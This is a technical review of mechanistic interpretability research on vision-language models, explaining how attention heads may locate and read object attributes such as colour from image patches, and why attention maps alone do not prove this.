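# How attention heads in multimodal transformers retrieve attributes of described objects from image regions

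## Background: what it means for a head to read an attribute from an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text as input and writes text in reply. Given a picture of several coloured shapes, it can say that the square is red and the circle is blue. To do that, the network has to carry each object's colour from the pixels to the point where it computes the next word. An attention head is a component that copies information from one part of the input to another, and a mid-sized VLM has about a thousand of them. Researchers have proposed that a small number of these heads carry the colour. Some heads attend mainly to the object the model is about to name, but it is harder to establish whether they also fetch the object's colour or shape from there.

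### From pixels to the next word

Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba, can be given a 280 by 280 pixel picture of a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle. A vision encoder of about 675 million parameters first cuts the picture into 400 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2-VL*). The encoder is a transformer, so information passes between patches over many layers. A small projection network then merges each block of two by two neighbouring patches into one vector of the width that the language model takes as input. The resulting 100 vectors are the image patch tokens, each representing a square of 28 by 28 pixels. The shapes in the test images of *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) measure 56 by 56 pixels, so each covers four tokens.

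The image patch tokens then enter the language backbone, the part of the VLM that began as an ordinary language model. The backbone treats them like any other token embeddings, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for the closely related Qwen2.5-VL. The words of the prompt follow as text tokens. Each image or text token has a running vector called its residual stream. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, a feedforward network works on each token separately, and both add their results to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final prompt token, just before the answer, into a score called a logit for each word or word-piece in its vocabulary. The model picks a token with a high logit, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

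A token in the backbone can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. The image comes first in the usual prompt format, so the image patch tokens are the same whether the user asks about the square or the circle. Any selection of one object over another must therefore happen at the text tokens. Wang and colleagues also give the backbone spatial information by numbering each image token by row and column, and the attention heads use these numbers when comparing tokens.

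An image patch token can carry information about more than its own 28 by 28 pixels. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from an object's image tokens whether the object stood first, second or third in a row. When they applied the same classifiers to the empty background, they found strips of confident predictions lined up with the nearby objects. The encoder had spread information about the layout well beyond the objects themselves. This result concerns position and doesn't show whether colour spreads in the same way, but it means that researchers need to measure what a patch token contains rather than infer it from the pixels the token covers.

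Qwen3-VL has the same three parts but adds a second route that carries vectors from several encoder layers into the backbone (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). According to *Counting Circuits* (2026), these vectors enter at the backbone's first three layers. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, uses a different encoder and a more direct connection.

### The arithmetic of one attention head

Words like "look", "read" and "attend" are shorthand for a short calculation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write it in a form that separates its parts, and the version here follows theirs with small changes. Let xⱼ be the residual stream at token j when it enters the layer, and let t be the final prompt token. The head computes a query at t, and a key and a value at every token j that t can draw on:

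q = W_Q xₜ

kⱼ = W_K xⱼ

vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

W_Q, W_K and W_V are matrices of weights that stay fixed after training. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for which Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, give the sizes, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers and these matrices reduce it to 128. The model has 36 layers with 32 heads each, 1,152 in all. The head next compares the query with each key and turns the resulting scores into attention weights:

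sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

sⱼ is the score of token j, q · kⱼ is the dot product (large when the two vectors point the same way), and d is the length of the query, 128 in this model. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range, though Elhage and colleagues leave this division out. The second line is the softmax function, with m running over all the tokens available to t, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. If the four patches of the green triangle each score 4 and a hundred other tokens score 0, the four patches together get about 69 per cent of the weight, and the other tokens share the remaining 31 per cent equally.

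Finally the head mixes the values in proportion to the weights, and writes the result back:

r = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

xₜ ← xₜ + W_O r

W_O is the output matrix, which expands the 128 numbers to 4,096 again so that the head can add them to the residual stream at t. (The equations omit a normalisation step, and also the rotation of queries and keys by which the row and column numbers come in.)

Elhage and colleagues conclude from this that queries and keys alone determine which tokens a head takes information from, while W_V and W_O determine what information it takes. A head could put 69 per cent of its weight on the green triangle and still copy nothing about its colour, because its value matrix keeps only the triangle's position. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) use this separation in their experiments, changing a head's queries to alter what it attends to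 and its values to alter what it copies.

"The head reads the colour of the triangle" has a fairly exact meaning. The weights aⱼ are concentrated on the triangle's patches, and the values vⱼ at those patches would be different if the triangle were pink instead of green. W_O passes that difference into the residual stream at t, and later layers turn it into a higher logit for "green".

### The binding problem

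Assouel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two images, one of a red square and a blue circle, the other of a blue square and a red circle. Both images contain the same colours and shapes, so to tell them apart, a system has to represent which colour goes with which shape. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

Under the head equations, an attention head could easily lose that information. Suppose that the value at each object is a colour vector plus a shape vector, and that a head divides its weight equally between the two objects. For the first image, its mixed value r is half of (red + square + blue + circle). For the second, it is half of (blue + square + red + circle), the same vector. Nothing downstream of that head could recover the pairing from its output. A head that concentrates on one object avoids the mixture, but something has to direct it to the right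 object.

People make binding errors too. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) cites experiments by the psychologist Anne Treisman and her colleagues around 1980, in which hurried viewers were prone to these errors when similar objects interfered with one another. Evaluations from 2024 found that VLMs performed poorly at counting and visual search, which people find easy, and Assouel and colleagues regard many of these failures as binding failures.

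An image has one advantage over a list of words, since an object's colour and shape appear in the same place. But the square in the example covers four patch tokens, none of which shows the whole square, so the model also needs some record of which patches belong together. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) assumes that each patch vector in a vision encoder is the sum of two parts, one for the patch's attributes and one for which other patches share its object. If this is roughly right, the vision encoder does part of the grouping before the language backbone starts.

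### Binding IDs in text-only models

The idea that a model might solve the binding problem with an index comes from work on text. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models short passages that placed, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for Bob's city. They proposed that the model stores the same abstract tag, a binding ID, at the name and the country in each pair. The tag does not depend on who or what is in the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

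In their account the tag is a vector that the model adds to the rest. The activation at the country a in pair number k is

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) encodes the country and b(k) is the binding ID. The activation at a name has the same form with its own pair of vectors. This makes a sharp prediction. Anyone who estimates the difference b(1) − b(0) by averaging over many passages, so that the particular countries wash out, should be able to swap the tags of France and Thailand by addition and subtraction, and the model should then place Alice in Bangkok.

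Feng and Steinhardt observed this in LLaMA-30b, an open language model. Without any edit, accuracy measured against the original passage was at least 0.99. When they swapped the tags on only the countries or only the names, accuracy fell to 0.03 or lower. When they swapped both, so that the pairs matched again, it returned to at least 0.97. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Tags they estimated from a task about coloured shapes also worked fairly well in the task about capitals, with an accuracy of 0.71 among three people, where guessing gives 0.33.

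This is strong evidence for a content-independent index, at least for short artificial passages. But Feng and Steinhardt also report a question-answering task that a model solves by another mechanism, which they call direct binding.

Tags that follow the order in which objects are mentioned can't be used for images, which have no such order. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) proposed that VLMs use visual space instead. It uses the term position ID for an internal code that represents an object's place, regardless of its colour or shape.

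### Two test tasks

Most of the evidence on colours and shapes comes from two simple tasks, both of which Assouel and colleagues use. In the caption task, the model is given an image and a caption that leaves out one object: "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". The correct continuation is "green triangle". The green triangle is the target object, meaning the object whose colour or shape the model is about to name. The model has to match the described objects to the image, identify the one missing from the caption, and name its colour and shape. The images contain two to sixteen objects.

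The colour question refers to the target by its shape, as in "what is the colour of the square?" In the 2025 version of the study, the model completes an equivalent sentence instead. The image in that version contains four objects, and no two share a shape or a colour, so either feature is enough to identify an object.

In the colour question, the text gives the object's shape, which the model can use to find the object. In the caption task, the text contains nothing about the target, so the model can identify it only by elimination.

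A VLM writes one token at a time. In the caption task, it computes "green" at the final "a". Once "green" has been added to the text, it computes "triangle" at that token. An experiment that intervenes at "a" and looks at the next word therefore tests only colour. Assouel and colleagues use this kind of test to identify their feature retrieval heads, with a colour word as the expected answer. The same heads might retrieve shape one token later, but that would need a separate test at "green".

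### The feature-retrieval hypothesis

The 2025 study proposes two stages: the model first computes the position ID of the target object, then uses it to retrieve the object's features from the corresponding image patches. The 2026 version adds an earlier stage, in which the model retrieves the position IDs of the objects that the prompt describes. The feature-retrieval hypothesis is about the final stage. It claims that certain heads use the target object's position ID to fetch its colour or shape from its patches.

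It helps to split the claim that a head reads an attribute from an image into five parts, because an experiment can confirm some parts without testing the others.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | At the token where the model computes the word, the head attends to the target object's patches. | The head gives the target's patches no more weight than it gives the patches of other objects. |
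| Addressing | The head finds those patches by the object's place. | The head's attention stays where it was when an experimenter changes the code for place and leaves colour and shape alone. |
| Content | The values at those patches carry the attribute. | The values that the head takes from a red object and from a green one in the same place do not differ in any way that reveals the colour. |
| Use | The head's output changes the word. | The model gives the same answer after an experimenter replaces the head's output with its output for a target of another colour. |
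| Need | The word fails without the head's reading of the object. | The model still names the right colour when the head cannot attend to the target's patches. |

Under several rival accounts, some of these claims would be true and others false. In the colour question, a head might find the square because its query and the keys of the square's patches both encode "square". The location claim would then be true, and the content claim might be too, but the addressing claim would be false because the head would be matching on shape.

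The caption task blocks that shortcut because the prompt never mentions the triangle, but it allows another. The model could gather every colour in the image and suppress the ones already in the caption. If the image contains red, blue and green, and the caption already mentions red and blue, the model could arrive at green without using any object's location. This is plausible, because Gandikota and colleagues cite work showing that language models suppress answers they have already given. Images in which objects share colours are a better test, because removing the colours already mentioned no longer singles out the target's colour.

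A third possibility is that the head may get the colour from the question's words instead of the image. Gandikota and colleagues also note that image information sometimes reaches the answer directly from the image tokens and sometimes through the question's words, depending on the task. If an earlier layer has already copied "red" from the image to the word "square" in the prompt, a later head can read it from there. The model would answer correctly, and the answer would depend on the later head's output, even though that head read nothing from the object's patches.

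A model can also use a head's output without needing it. If twenty heads carry the same colour, replacing the output of one may shift the logits a little, while removing it does not hurt the model's performance. If the model fails when a head is blocked, the cause may be the loss of the colour or of something else the head supplied to later layers, such as the object's location.

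## Where the heads look when the model names an attribute

The claim about location is the easiest of the feature-retrieval hypothesis's five claims to test. A model computes its attention weights every time it runs, so a researcher can save them at the token before "green" and add up the weight each head gives to the triangle's patches. It is harder to decide which heads and tokens to examine and what to compare the weights with.

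Researchers mapped attention weights before transformers existed. In *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), Xu, Ba and colleagues trained a captioning model that assigned a weight to each of 196 image locations before writing each word. When they displayed the weights as brightness over the picture, the brightest area often fell on the object that the word named. Two years later, in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, Liu, Mao and colleagues objected that such maps had been judged only by eye, from a few examples, and proposed measuring how much of the weight falls inside a region marked by human annotators. Transformers such as LXMERT (2019) then used cross-attention layers in which each word's query attends only to keys and values from the image. In all these designs the weights over the image sum to one, even for a word like "of" that names nothing visible. In Qwen2-VL and similar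 models, image and text tokens share one sequence, so a head can give almost all its weight to text. The total weight on the image therefore differs between heads, and a map that shows only the image can make a head look important even if it barely attends to the image.

### The June 2025 attention profile

The most direct measurement for colours comes from the June 2025 version of the study by Assouel and colleagues. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B images of four differently coloured objects in a two-by-two grid, each object covering four patches. The caption described three of the objects and stopped at the "a" before the fourth. The researchers examined two groups of heads, the feature retrieval heads and the heads that compute the target's position, which this version calls position ID heads. From each group they took the five heads with the highest causal mediation scores, which measure how far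 patching a head's output shifts the answer, and averaged those heads' attention from each token to every other.

As the location claim predicts, at each "a" the feature retrieval heads attended mainly to the patches of the object the caption was about to describe. At the "a" before the second object, for instance, they attended mainly to the second object's patches.

At the same tokens, the position ID heads attended mainly to the words describing the previous object and to the comma after them. Assouel and colleagues infer that the model stores at those words the positions of the objects it has already described, and that the position ID heads use this information to avoid describing an object twice. Patching either group of heads can change the colour the model names, so a head can affect the colour while attending mostly to text.

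The paper does not quantify "mainly". It shows each profile as a heat map, with a colour scale marked up to 0.6 for the feature retrieval heads and 0.3 for the position ID heads, and does not give values for individual cells in the text. For comparison, an image of this size has 100 patch tokens, so a head that spread all its weight evenly over the image would give one object 4 per cent.

The heat map also includes the colour words of the first three objects, which are the tokens at which the model computes the shape. The fourth object has no such token because the caption ends at "a". The paper discusses only the "a" tokens, so its findings about where the heads attend are evidence only about colour.

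Another complication is that only the last "a" has a single correct continuation. At the second "a", three objects are still undescribed, and the caption doesn't determine which comes next. However, when Assouel and colleagues asked the model to list four objects in a two-by-two grid, it went in reading order, from upper left to lower right, in every test image. If the captions in the attention analysis used the same order, the heads were attending at each "a" to the object the model would probably have named.

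An average over five heads can also hide differences between them. The same paper gives an example from a third group, the semantic matching heads, which match the words describing an object to the image. On average, the ten highest-scoring heads in this group attend from an object's description to that object's patches. But one of them, head 14 in layer 17, attends mainly to the next object, so at the words for the first object it attends to the second. When the researchers changed the order of the caption, this head attended to whichever object came next in reading order, rather than the one the caption described next. Another, head 22 in layer 19, attended briefly to the object in the caption and then to the upper-left object, which the caption had not yet mentioned. The paper shows such individual maps only for the semantic matching heads, so it is unclear whether each of the five feature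 retrieval heads attends to the target or only some of them do so strongly.

The attention profile is not in the main text of the ICLR 2026 version. In that version, Assouel and colleagues extend the study from one model to seven and support the retrieval claim by patching heads and editing queries and keys. The 2025 profile covers one model and one arrangement of objects.

### The gaze score

Assouel and colleagues picked heads by their effect on the answer and then examined what those heads attended to. Gandikota and Bau instead picked heads by attention alone and then tested whether those heads affected the answer. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B with comic strips, because a strip has clear regions in a known order. They made each strip by scaling six consecutive panels from a comic to the same height and joining them side by side into one image.

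For every strip they ran the model six times. The prompt asked what was happening in the first panel from the left, then in the second, and so on, with no other change in wording. In each run they recorded every head's attention weights from the final prompt token to the image tokens, and added up the weights within each panel. This gives six totals for each of six questions, which fill a 6 × 6 matrix A for each head. The entry Aₖⱼ is the weight that the head gives to panel j when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. The gaze score is the mean of the diagonal:

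gaze score = (1/6) Σₖ Aₖₖ

A head scores 0.6 if it always gives 60 per cent of its weight to the panel the question asks about, but only 0.1 if it gives 60 per cent to the first panel regardless of the question, because five of its six diagonal entries are then zero.

Gandikota and Bau use the raw weights, without rescaling them to sum to one over the image. A head that gives 99 per cent of its weight to text and 1 per cent to the right panel therefore scores 0.01. With rescaling, it would get a perfect score of 1, although almost nothing it copies comes from the image.

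The raw score combines how much a head attends to the image with how well its attention follows the question. If a head's attention doesn't vary with the question, the six rows of its matrix are identical, so its diagonal adds up to at most one and its score can't exceed 1/6, or about 0.17. Any higher score means that the head's attention varies with the question to some extent. At or below that level, a head whose attention doesn't vary with the question can rank above one whose attention does. For example, a head that spreads all its weight evenly over the strip scores 0.17, while a head that gives 15 per cent to the correct panel every time and nothing to the others scores 0.15.

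Most of the 1,152 heads score 0.05 or less, while the highest scores exceed 0.5. Gandikota and Bau keep the top 100, the number at which redirecting the heads' attention changed the answer most effectively. These attention-selected gaze heads are concentrated in layers 20 to 28 of 36, with almost none before layer 15 and only a few weak ones after layer 30.

A high gaze score is evidence of location, but in a somewhat different task from naming a colour. In that task, the question gives the place in words ("the third panel from the left"), and the answer describes an event. In the caption task, the model has to infer the place, and the target is a shape covering four patches instead of a whole panel. The same method could be applied to attributes by asking for the colour of each shape in a single image of a red square and a blue circle, and measuring how the attention weight moves between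 them.

Gandikota and Bau also computed the score for Qwen2-VL-7B, the model in the 2025 attention profile. Its ten highest-scoring heads are in layers 19 to 24, and Assouel and colleagues found most of the feature retrieval heads in layers 21 to 27. Each of these layers has 28 heads, so the two methods may have found different heads even where the layers overlap.

### Attention during a free description

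The prompts for the gaze score name a panel. To test whether the same heads follow the model's own description, Gandikota and Bau asked Qwen3-VL-8B to describe all six panels in order and recorded the heads' attention at every token it wrote. They used value-weighted attention, which also accounts for the size of the value vector at each token, so it discounts patches that have a large weight but add little to a head's output because their value vectors are tiny. This measure reflects how much a head takes from each place better than raw weights do, but it doesn't show what the head takes.

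The attention of the 100 heads stays on the first panel while the model describes it, moves to the second within a few tokens of the description moving on, and continues this way through all six. Plotted over time, this attention forms a staircase. A comparison set of 100 random heads shows no such pattern.

To test whether the staircase came from a fixed left-to-right sweep, Gandikota and Bau asked the model to describe the panels in reverse order. The same heads' attention started at the sixth panel and stepped back to the first, matching the text. This rules out a fixed sweep and is good evidence that the heads' attention follows the description.

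The timing is too coarse to show where attention falls at a single word. A description of a panel runs to many tokens, so attention that arrives a few tokens late is still on the right panel for most of them. A colour takes only one or two tokens, so the location claim holds for colours only if attention is on the object at the exact token where the model computes the colour word. The 2025 profile tests this more closely.

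Photographs have no panels, so Gandikota and Bau defined the regions through the text. They asked the model to describe a photograph in detail, which produced about 300 tokens, and used another language model, Claude Sonnet, to divide the description into spans, each about one part of the image. One span, about notebooks and a pen, ran from token 48 to token 97. For each span, they averaged the value-weighted attention of the 100 heads over all its tokens and displayed the result as a heat map on the photograph.

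The maps broadly match the text. In one photograph, attention is at the upper left when the model describes an easel, in the centre for a plant and at the upper right for a globe. In another, attention is at the lower left for the notebooks and pen and at the upper right for a potted succulent. Gandikota and Bau describe the match as consistent but less precise than in comics. These are a handful of examples judged by eye, the same kind of evidence that Liu, Mao and colleagues criticised in 2017. Each map also averages over dozens of tokens, so it can't isolate the moment when the model names a colour.

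Gandikota and colleagues later showed Qwen3-VL-8B photographs from COCO, a large public collection with labelled objects, and asked questions with several answers, such as which animals are in the image. In 83.6 per cent of lists, the gaze heads at the comma after an answer attended more to the object the model named next than to the one it had just named.

This test uses the 32 patch-selected gaze heads, which Gandikota and colleagues chose because patching their queries changes which region the model reads from. Of these, 23 are also among the 100 heads that Gandikota and Bau chose by attention.

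The test at the comma addresses the location claim more directly than the heat maps do, because the researchers measured attention just before the model names the next object. Heads with no preference between the two objects would score about 50 per cent. But the test compares only those two objects, so a head that gives 3 per cent of its weight to the next object and 2 per cent to the previous one counts as a success. The test also covers only the names of objects, not their colours or shapes.

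### Other ways to choose heads by attention

Other researchers had picked out heads by their attention to images before the gaze score. Their methods need only one question per image, and they rely on one or both of two quantities. The image attention ratio R is the total weight that a head gives to image tokens. The entropy H describes how widely that weight is spread over the image:

R = Σⱼ aⱼ

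H = −Σⱼ (aⱼ / R) log (aⱼ / R)

Both sums run over the image tokens. If a head gives 60 per cent of its weight to the image, R is 0.6. If it spreads that weight evenly over four patches, H is log 4, or about 1.4, and if over 100 patches, H is about 4.6. A head with a high R and a low H attends strongly to a small part of the image.

Kang, Kim and colleagues introduced localization heads in 2025 and used them to locate the object that a phrase refers to. As Gandikota and Bau describe the method, it keeps the heads whose total image attention is above a threshold and ranks them from lowest to highest spatial entropy, which is computed on the two-dimensional grid of patches. Kang, Kim and colleagues found that the attention maps of three heads were enough to draw a box around the object.

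Deng and Yang proposed MaskCD in 2025 to reduce false statements about images. It identifies image heads using only the total attention weight each head places on the image. A head qualifies if its total is more than 2.5 standard deviations above its layer's average. MaskCD then hides the image from these heads to produce deliberately worse predictions, which it subtracts from the normal ones.

Neither criterion measures whether a head attends to the right object. A head that always attended to the upper-left corner could have a high R and a very low H, but it would be useless for naming the colour of anything elsewhere. The gaze score penalises such a head because it compares several questions about the same image.

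Gandikota and Bau applied all three criteria to Qwen3-VL-8B and counted how many heads they had in common:

| Sets compared | Shared heads in the top 10 | Shared heads in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze score and image heads | 0 | 43 |
| Gaze score and localization heads | 1 | 26 |
| Image heads and localization heads | 0 | 33 |
| All three | 0 | 13 |

Two random sets of 100 heads would share about nine, and three random sets would share fewer than one. The criteria are therefore related, as expected, since all of them give higher scores to heads that attend to the image. But their top-ten lists have almost no heads in common. A researcher who examined only the top ten image heads would miss all ten heads that best follow the question.

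MaskCD and the gaze score disagree partly because their criteria differ. MaskCD compares heads within a layer, so a head can qualify by standing out in a layer where most heads attend very little to the image. The gaze score ranks the heads of all layers together, and such a head may rank low.

The comparison with localization heads may also exaggerate the difference. Gandikota and Bau report that they averaged each head's attention over the six panel questions and the 500 strips before applying the localization criterion. After that averaging, a head that attended only to the correct panel in every run would appear to spread its attention over the whole strip. It would have high entropy and rank low among localization heads. Computing the entropy for each question separately and then averaging would avoid this, and might bring the two sets closer together.

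## Why attending to an object does not prove reading it

Attention weights are enough to test the location claim. The content and use claims also depend on what the value vectors contain and what later layers do with them, which the weights don't show.

Some heads attend to the right object without fetching the answer from it. Gandikota and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of panels that each held a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside the star. At the word "star", sixteen heads in layers 15 to 21 match the request against the image and select the star's panel. The researchers replaced these heads' values with those from a different image, but kept the queries and keys selecting the same panel. The model's answer stayed the same in 95.4 per cent of cases. They conclude that these heads copy the panel's location, and that other heads fetch the letter later, at the colon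 where the answer begins. An attention map at "star" would still show the first heads attending to the panel that contains the answer.

### A worked example

Suppose that a head at the final prompt token gives all its weight to three tokens just before the model writes "red". The numbers here are invented:

| Token | Attention weight | Contribution of its value to the logit of "red" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
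| Patch of the target object | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Neighbouring patch | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| Text token | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |

The third column shows how much each token would add to the logit if it received all the head's weight. The head actually adds 1.06, the sum of the products. The target patch is by far the brightest on an attention map, but it supplies only about 6 per cent of the head's support for "red". More than half comes from the text token, which a map of the image would leave out.

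The same arithmetic applies to any head. Let u be the vector that the model multiplies with the final residual stream to get the logit of "red". Ignoring the last normalisation step and any later layers, the head adds

u · W_O r = Σⱼ aⱼ (u · W_O vⱼ)

to that logit. An attention map shows aⱼ and omits the part in brackets.

The products don't show where the colour originally came from. An earlier part of the model may have copied it from the target object into the neighbouring patch or the text token. The head would then get "red" from the target only indirectly, whereas the content claim requires the head to get it from the target's own patches.

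*Focus Matters* (2026) found a milder mismatch in real VLMs when it compared the attention that weakly attended tokens receive with how much their values contribute to the heads' outputs. These tokens had more influence than their weights would suggest, but they did not dominate the output as the two weakly attended tokens do in the invented example.

### Putting the values back

One remedy is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector the head would copy. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposed this measure, ‖aⱼ W_O vⱼ‖ in the notation used here, and applied it to BERT, an early transformer for text. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads give very large weights to the marker that separates two passages. Across 992 Wikipedia sequences, the vectors at this marker tended to be shorter where the weights were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69,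 compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The heads were therefore copying little from the marker despite attending to it heavily, which supports an earlier suggestion that a head with nothing useful to collect places its weight there.

The value-weighted attention that Gandikota and Bau used to follow free descriptions is a measure of this kind. In the worked example, it would help if the target's vector were short. With lengths of 0.2, 4.5 and 2.5 for the three tokens, the products are 0.12, 0.45 and 0.75, and the target drops to last place. But a long vector can still contribute almost nothing to "red" if it points in another direction. If the target's vector had length 5 because it encoded the object's position, its product would be 3.0, which is 71 per cent of the total and more than its raw weight of 60 per cent.

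Direct logit attribution avoids this error by using the vector's direction as well as its length. It calculates the last column of the table, the amount that each token adds to the logit through this head. Researchers need to take the difference between a patch's contributions to "red" and to other colours, because a patch that adds 4.0 to the logits of both "red" and "green" favours neither.

This method counts only what a head adds directly to the final logits, so it misses indirect effects. Gandikota and colleagues report that gaze heads return a concept that does not depend on the language of the question, and that later heads and the last feedforward layers turn it into a word. A head could therefore retrieve the colour but score low because it writes very little in the direction of the word "red", even if the model relied on it. A head that only copies "red" from a text token could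 also score highly.

### The attention-as-explanation debate

Researchers working on text debated the same problem in 2019. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined text classifiers and question-answering models with a single attention layer. A typical classifier processed a film review with a recurrent network, took an attention-weighted average over its words, and labelled the review positive or negative. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the label, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. The weights often correlated only weakly with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word, and with the effect of leaving a word out.

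Jain and Wallace then searched for other weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, first by shuffling the original weights and then by looking for a set as different from them as possible. They found such weights easily, and argued that if very different weights lead to the same prediction, the original weights can't be a faithful explanation of it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the new ones. The task also allows many combinations of weights to give the same result, because an average IMDb film review in their data has 179 tokens, and all 179 weights feed into a single yes-or-no decision. Finding another possible explanation also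 does not make the original one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. First, they made all the attention weights equal. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by less than 0.01. They concluded that these datasets were useless for the debate because the models hardly needed attention to solve them. They also trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights varied with the starting point alone.

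Next, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. The models succeeded, although their weights could not differ from the originals as much as those Jain and Wallace had found. In the last test, they gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On IMDb, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitating models' weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. The exception was a dataset of hospital records about anaemia, where the imitating models' weights worked as well as the originals.

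The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights exist for some tasks, and they warn against treating attention as the only true explanation of a prediction. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith found that multiplying weights by their gradients identified the words that mattered to a decision better than using the weights alone.

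Some of these arguments apply to single heads in a VLM. If an experimenter changes one head's attention weights and the model still answers "red", the head may still have been reading the colour, since other heads can supply that information too. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to overwriting weights is also relevant, because forcing a head to attend to a chosen patch may put it in a state that the model never reaches by itself. Changing the queries or keys and letting the model compute the weights is closer to its normal operation.

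The argument that attention weights can change without changing the output is weaker for colours. If four objects all have different colours, moving a head's weight from one object to another should change the colour it supplies. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that, in Jain and Wallace's results, it was much harder to shuffle the weights without changing the output when the task was question answering over news articles. Naming one object's colour is more like that task than like sorting reviews into two classes.

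Similarly weak correlations appear in VLMs. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether the spatial pattern of attention predicts whether an answer is correct. The attention features explained at most 8 per cent of the variance, even for the heads with the largest direct contributions to the logits. The study also found that attention was causally necessary for the models' answers. An attention map can therefore predict correctness poorly even though the model depends on the attention it shows.

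### Visual attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token holds useful information. In language models, much of the spare weight goes to tokens with little meaning, called attention sinks, such as punctuation or the start-of-text marker. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that certain image tokens play the same role in VLMs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same few irrelevant patches had high weights whether the word being processed was "knife" or "cup".

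Kang and colleagues detect these sinks from the residual stream instead of the attention map. A sink token has extremely large values at a few fixed positions in its vector, which are the same positions as in the marker at the start of the text. For each token with vector x of length n, they compute

φ(x) = max |x_d| / √((1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ²)

where d runs over those positions, 1415 and 2533 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B. The denominator is the typical size of an entry in the vector. Kang and colleagues classify a token as a sink if φ is at least 20. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the large values appear at layer 2 and persist to the last layer.

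To test whether the model uses these sink tokens, Kang and colleagues blocked text tokens from attending to them. Performance barely changed, but it dropped considerably when they blocked the same number of random image tokens instead. The sinks also contributed much less to the residual stream than other image tokens did, as measured by Kobayashi and colleagues' method of weighted vector length.

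Most sinks lie in the background, but position does not reliably identify them. In Pascal-VOC, a public collection of images with outlined objects, 90.5 per cent of sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9 per cent of all image tokens. Some sinks therefore fall on objects, where an attention map could make them look like evidence of reading.

Kang and colleagues also moved 60 per cent of the attention weight on sinks to other image tokens, in heads that already gave much of their image attention to non-sink tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, rose from 84.8 to 85.9 per cent. When they did this in every head, the model could no longer produce usable answers. A sink may therefore be useful as a place to put weight, even though the token supplies little information.

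The share of attention that sinks take varies between models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that, at each model's peak layer, sinks took between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image in seven of ten VLMs, and at most 12 per cent in the other three. They took 66 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B, the model in which Gandikota and Bau found their gaze heads. The language model seems to matter more than the vision encoder. Sinks took 2 per cent in InternVL3-8B and 24 per cent in InternVL3.5-8B, which share an encoder but use different language models.

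*SAGE* (2026) finds that attention in the early and final layers tends to concentrate on nearly the same image regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt. An attention map averaged over all layers would therefore mix the two patterns.

Vision encoders also have sinks, which need separate treatment. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) finds that the language backbone makes little use of the encoder's sinks and mostly uses other image tokens, which look almost the same from one image to the next. But *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) finds that the encoder's sinks carry coarse information about the scene and affect the model's output. Deleting every unusual token could therefore remove information the model uses.

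A fixed attention sink is easiest to recognise when the image stays the same and the question changes. The gaze score uses that comparison, so a sink in one panel adds little to it. In the 2025 attention profile, the feature retrieval heads' attention moved from object to object as the caption progressed, which a fixed sink could not produce.

### Averaging, selection and layout

Even when researchers account for values and sinks, averaging can make a study's attention maps misleading. An average over heads can hide differences between them, as it did for the semantic matching heads, and an average over images can hide how one head's behavior varies from image to image. A head that puts 0.8 of its weight on the target in half the images and none in the rest averages 0.4, although it doesn't put 0.4 there in any single image. Reporting each head separately, with the spread over individual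 images, would reveal both kinds of difference.

Which heads attend to an object may also depend on the phrase that describes it. In *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, Park and Han (2026) use attention maps to locate the objects named in a caption. They suppress attention sinks and then choose heads separately for each phrase, because different heads locate different phrases in the same image. Averaging over all phrases would hide these differences.

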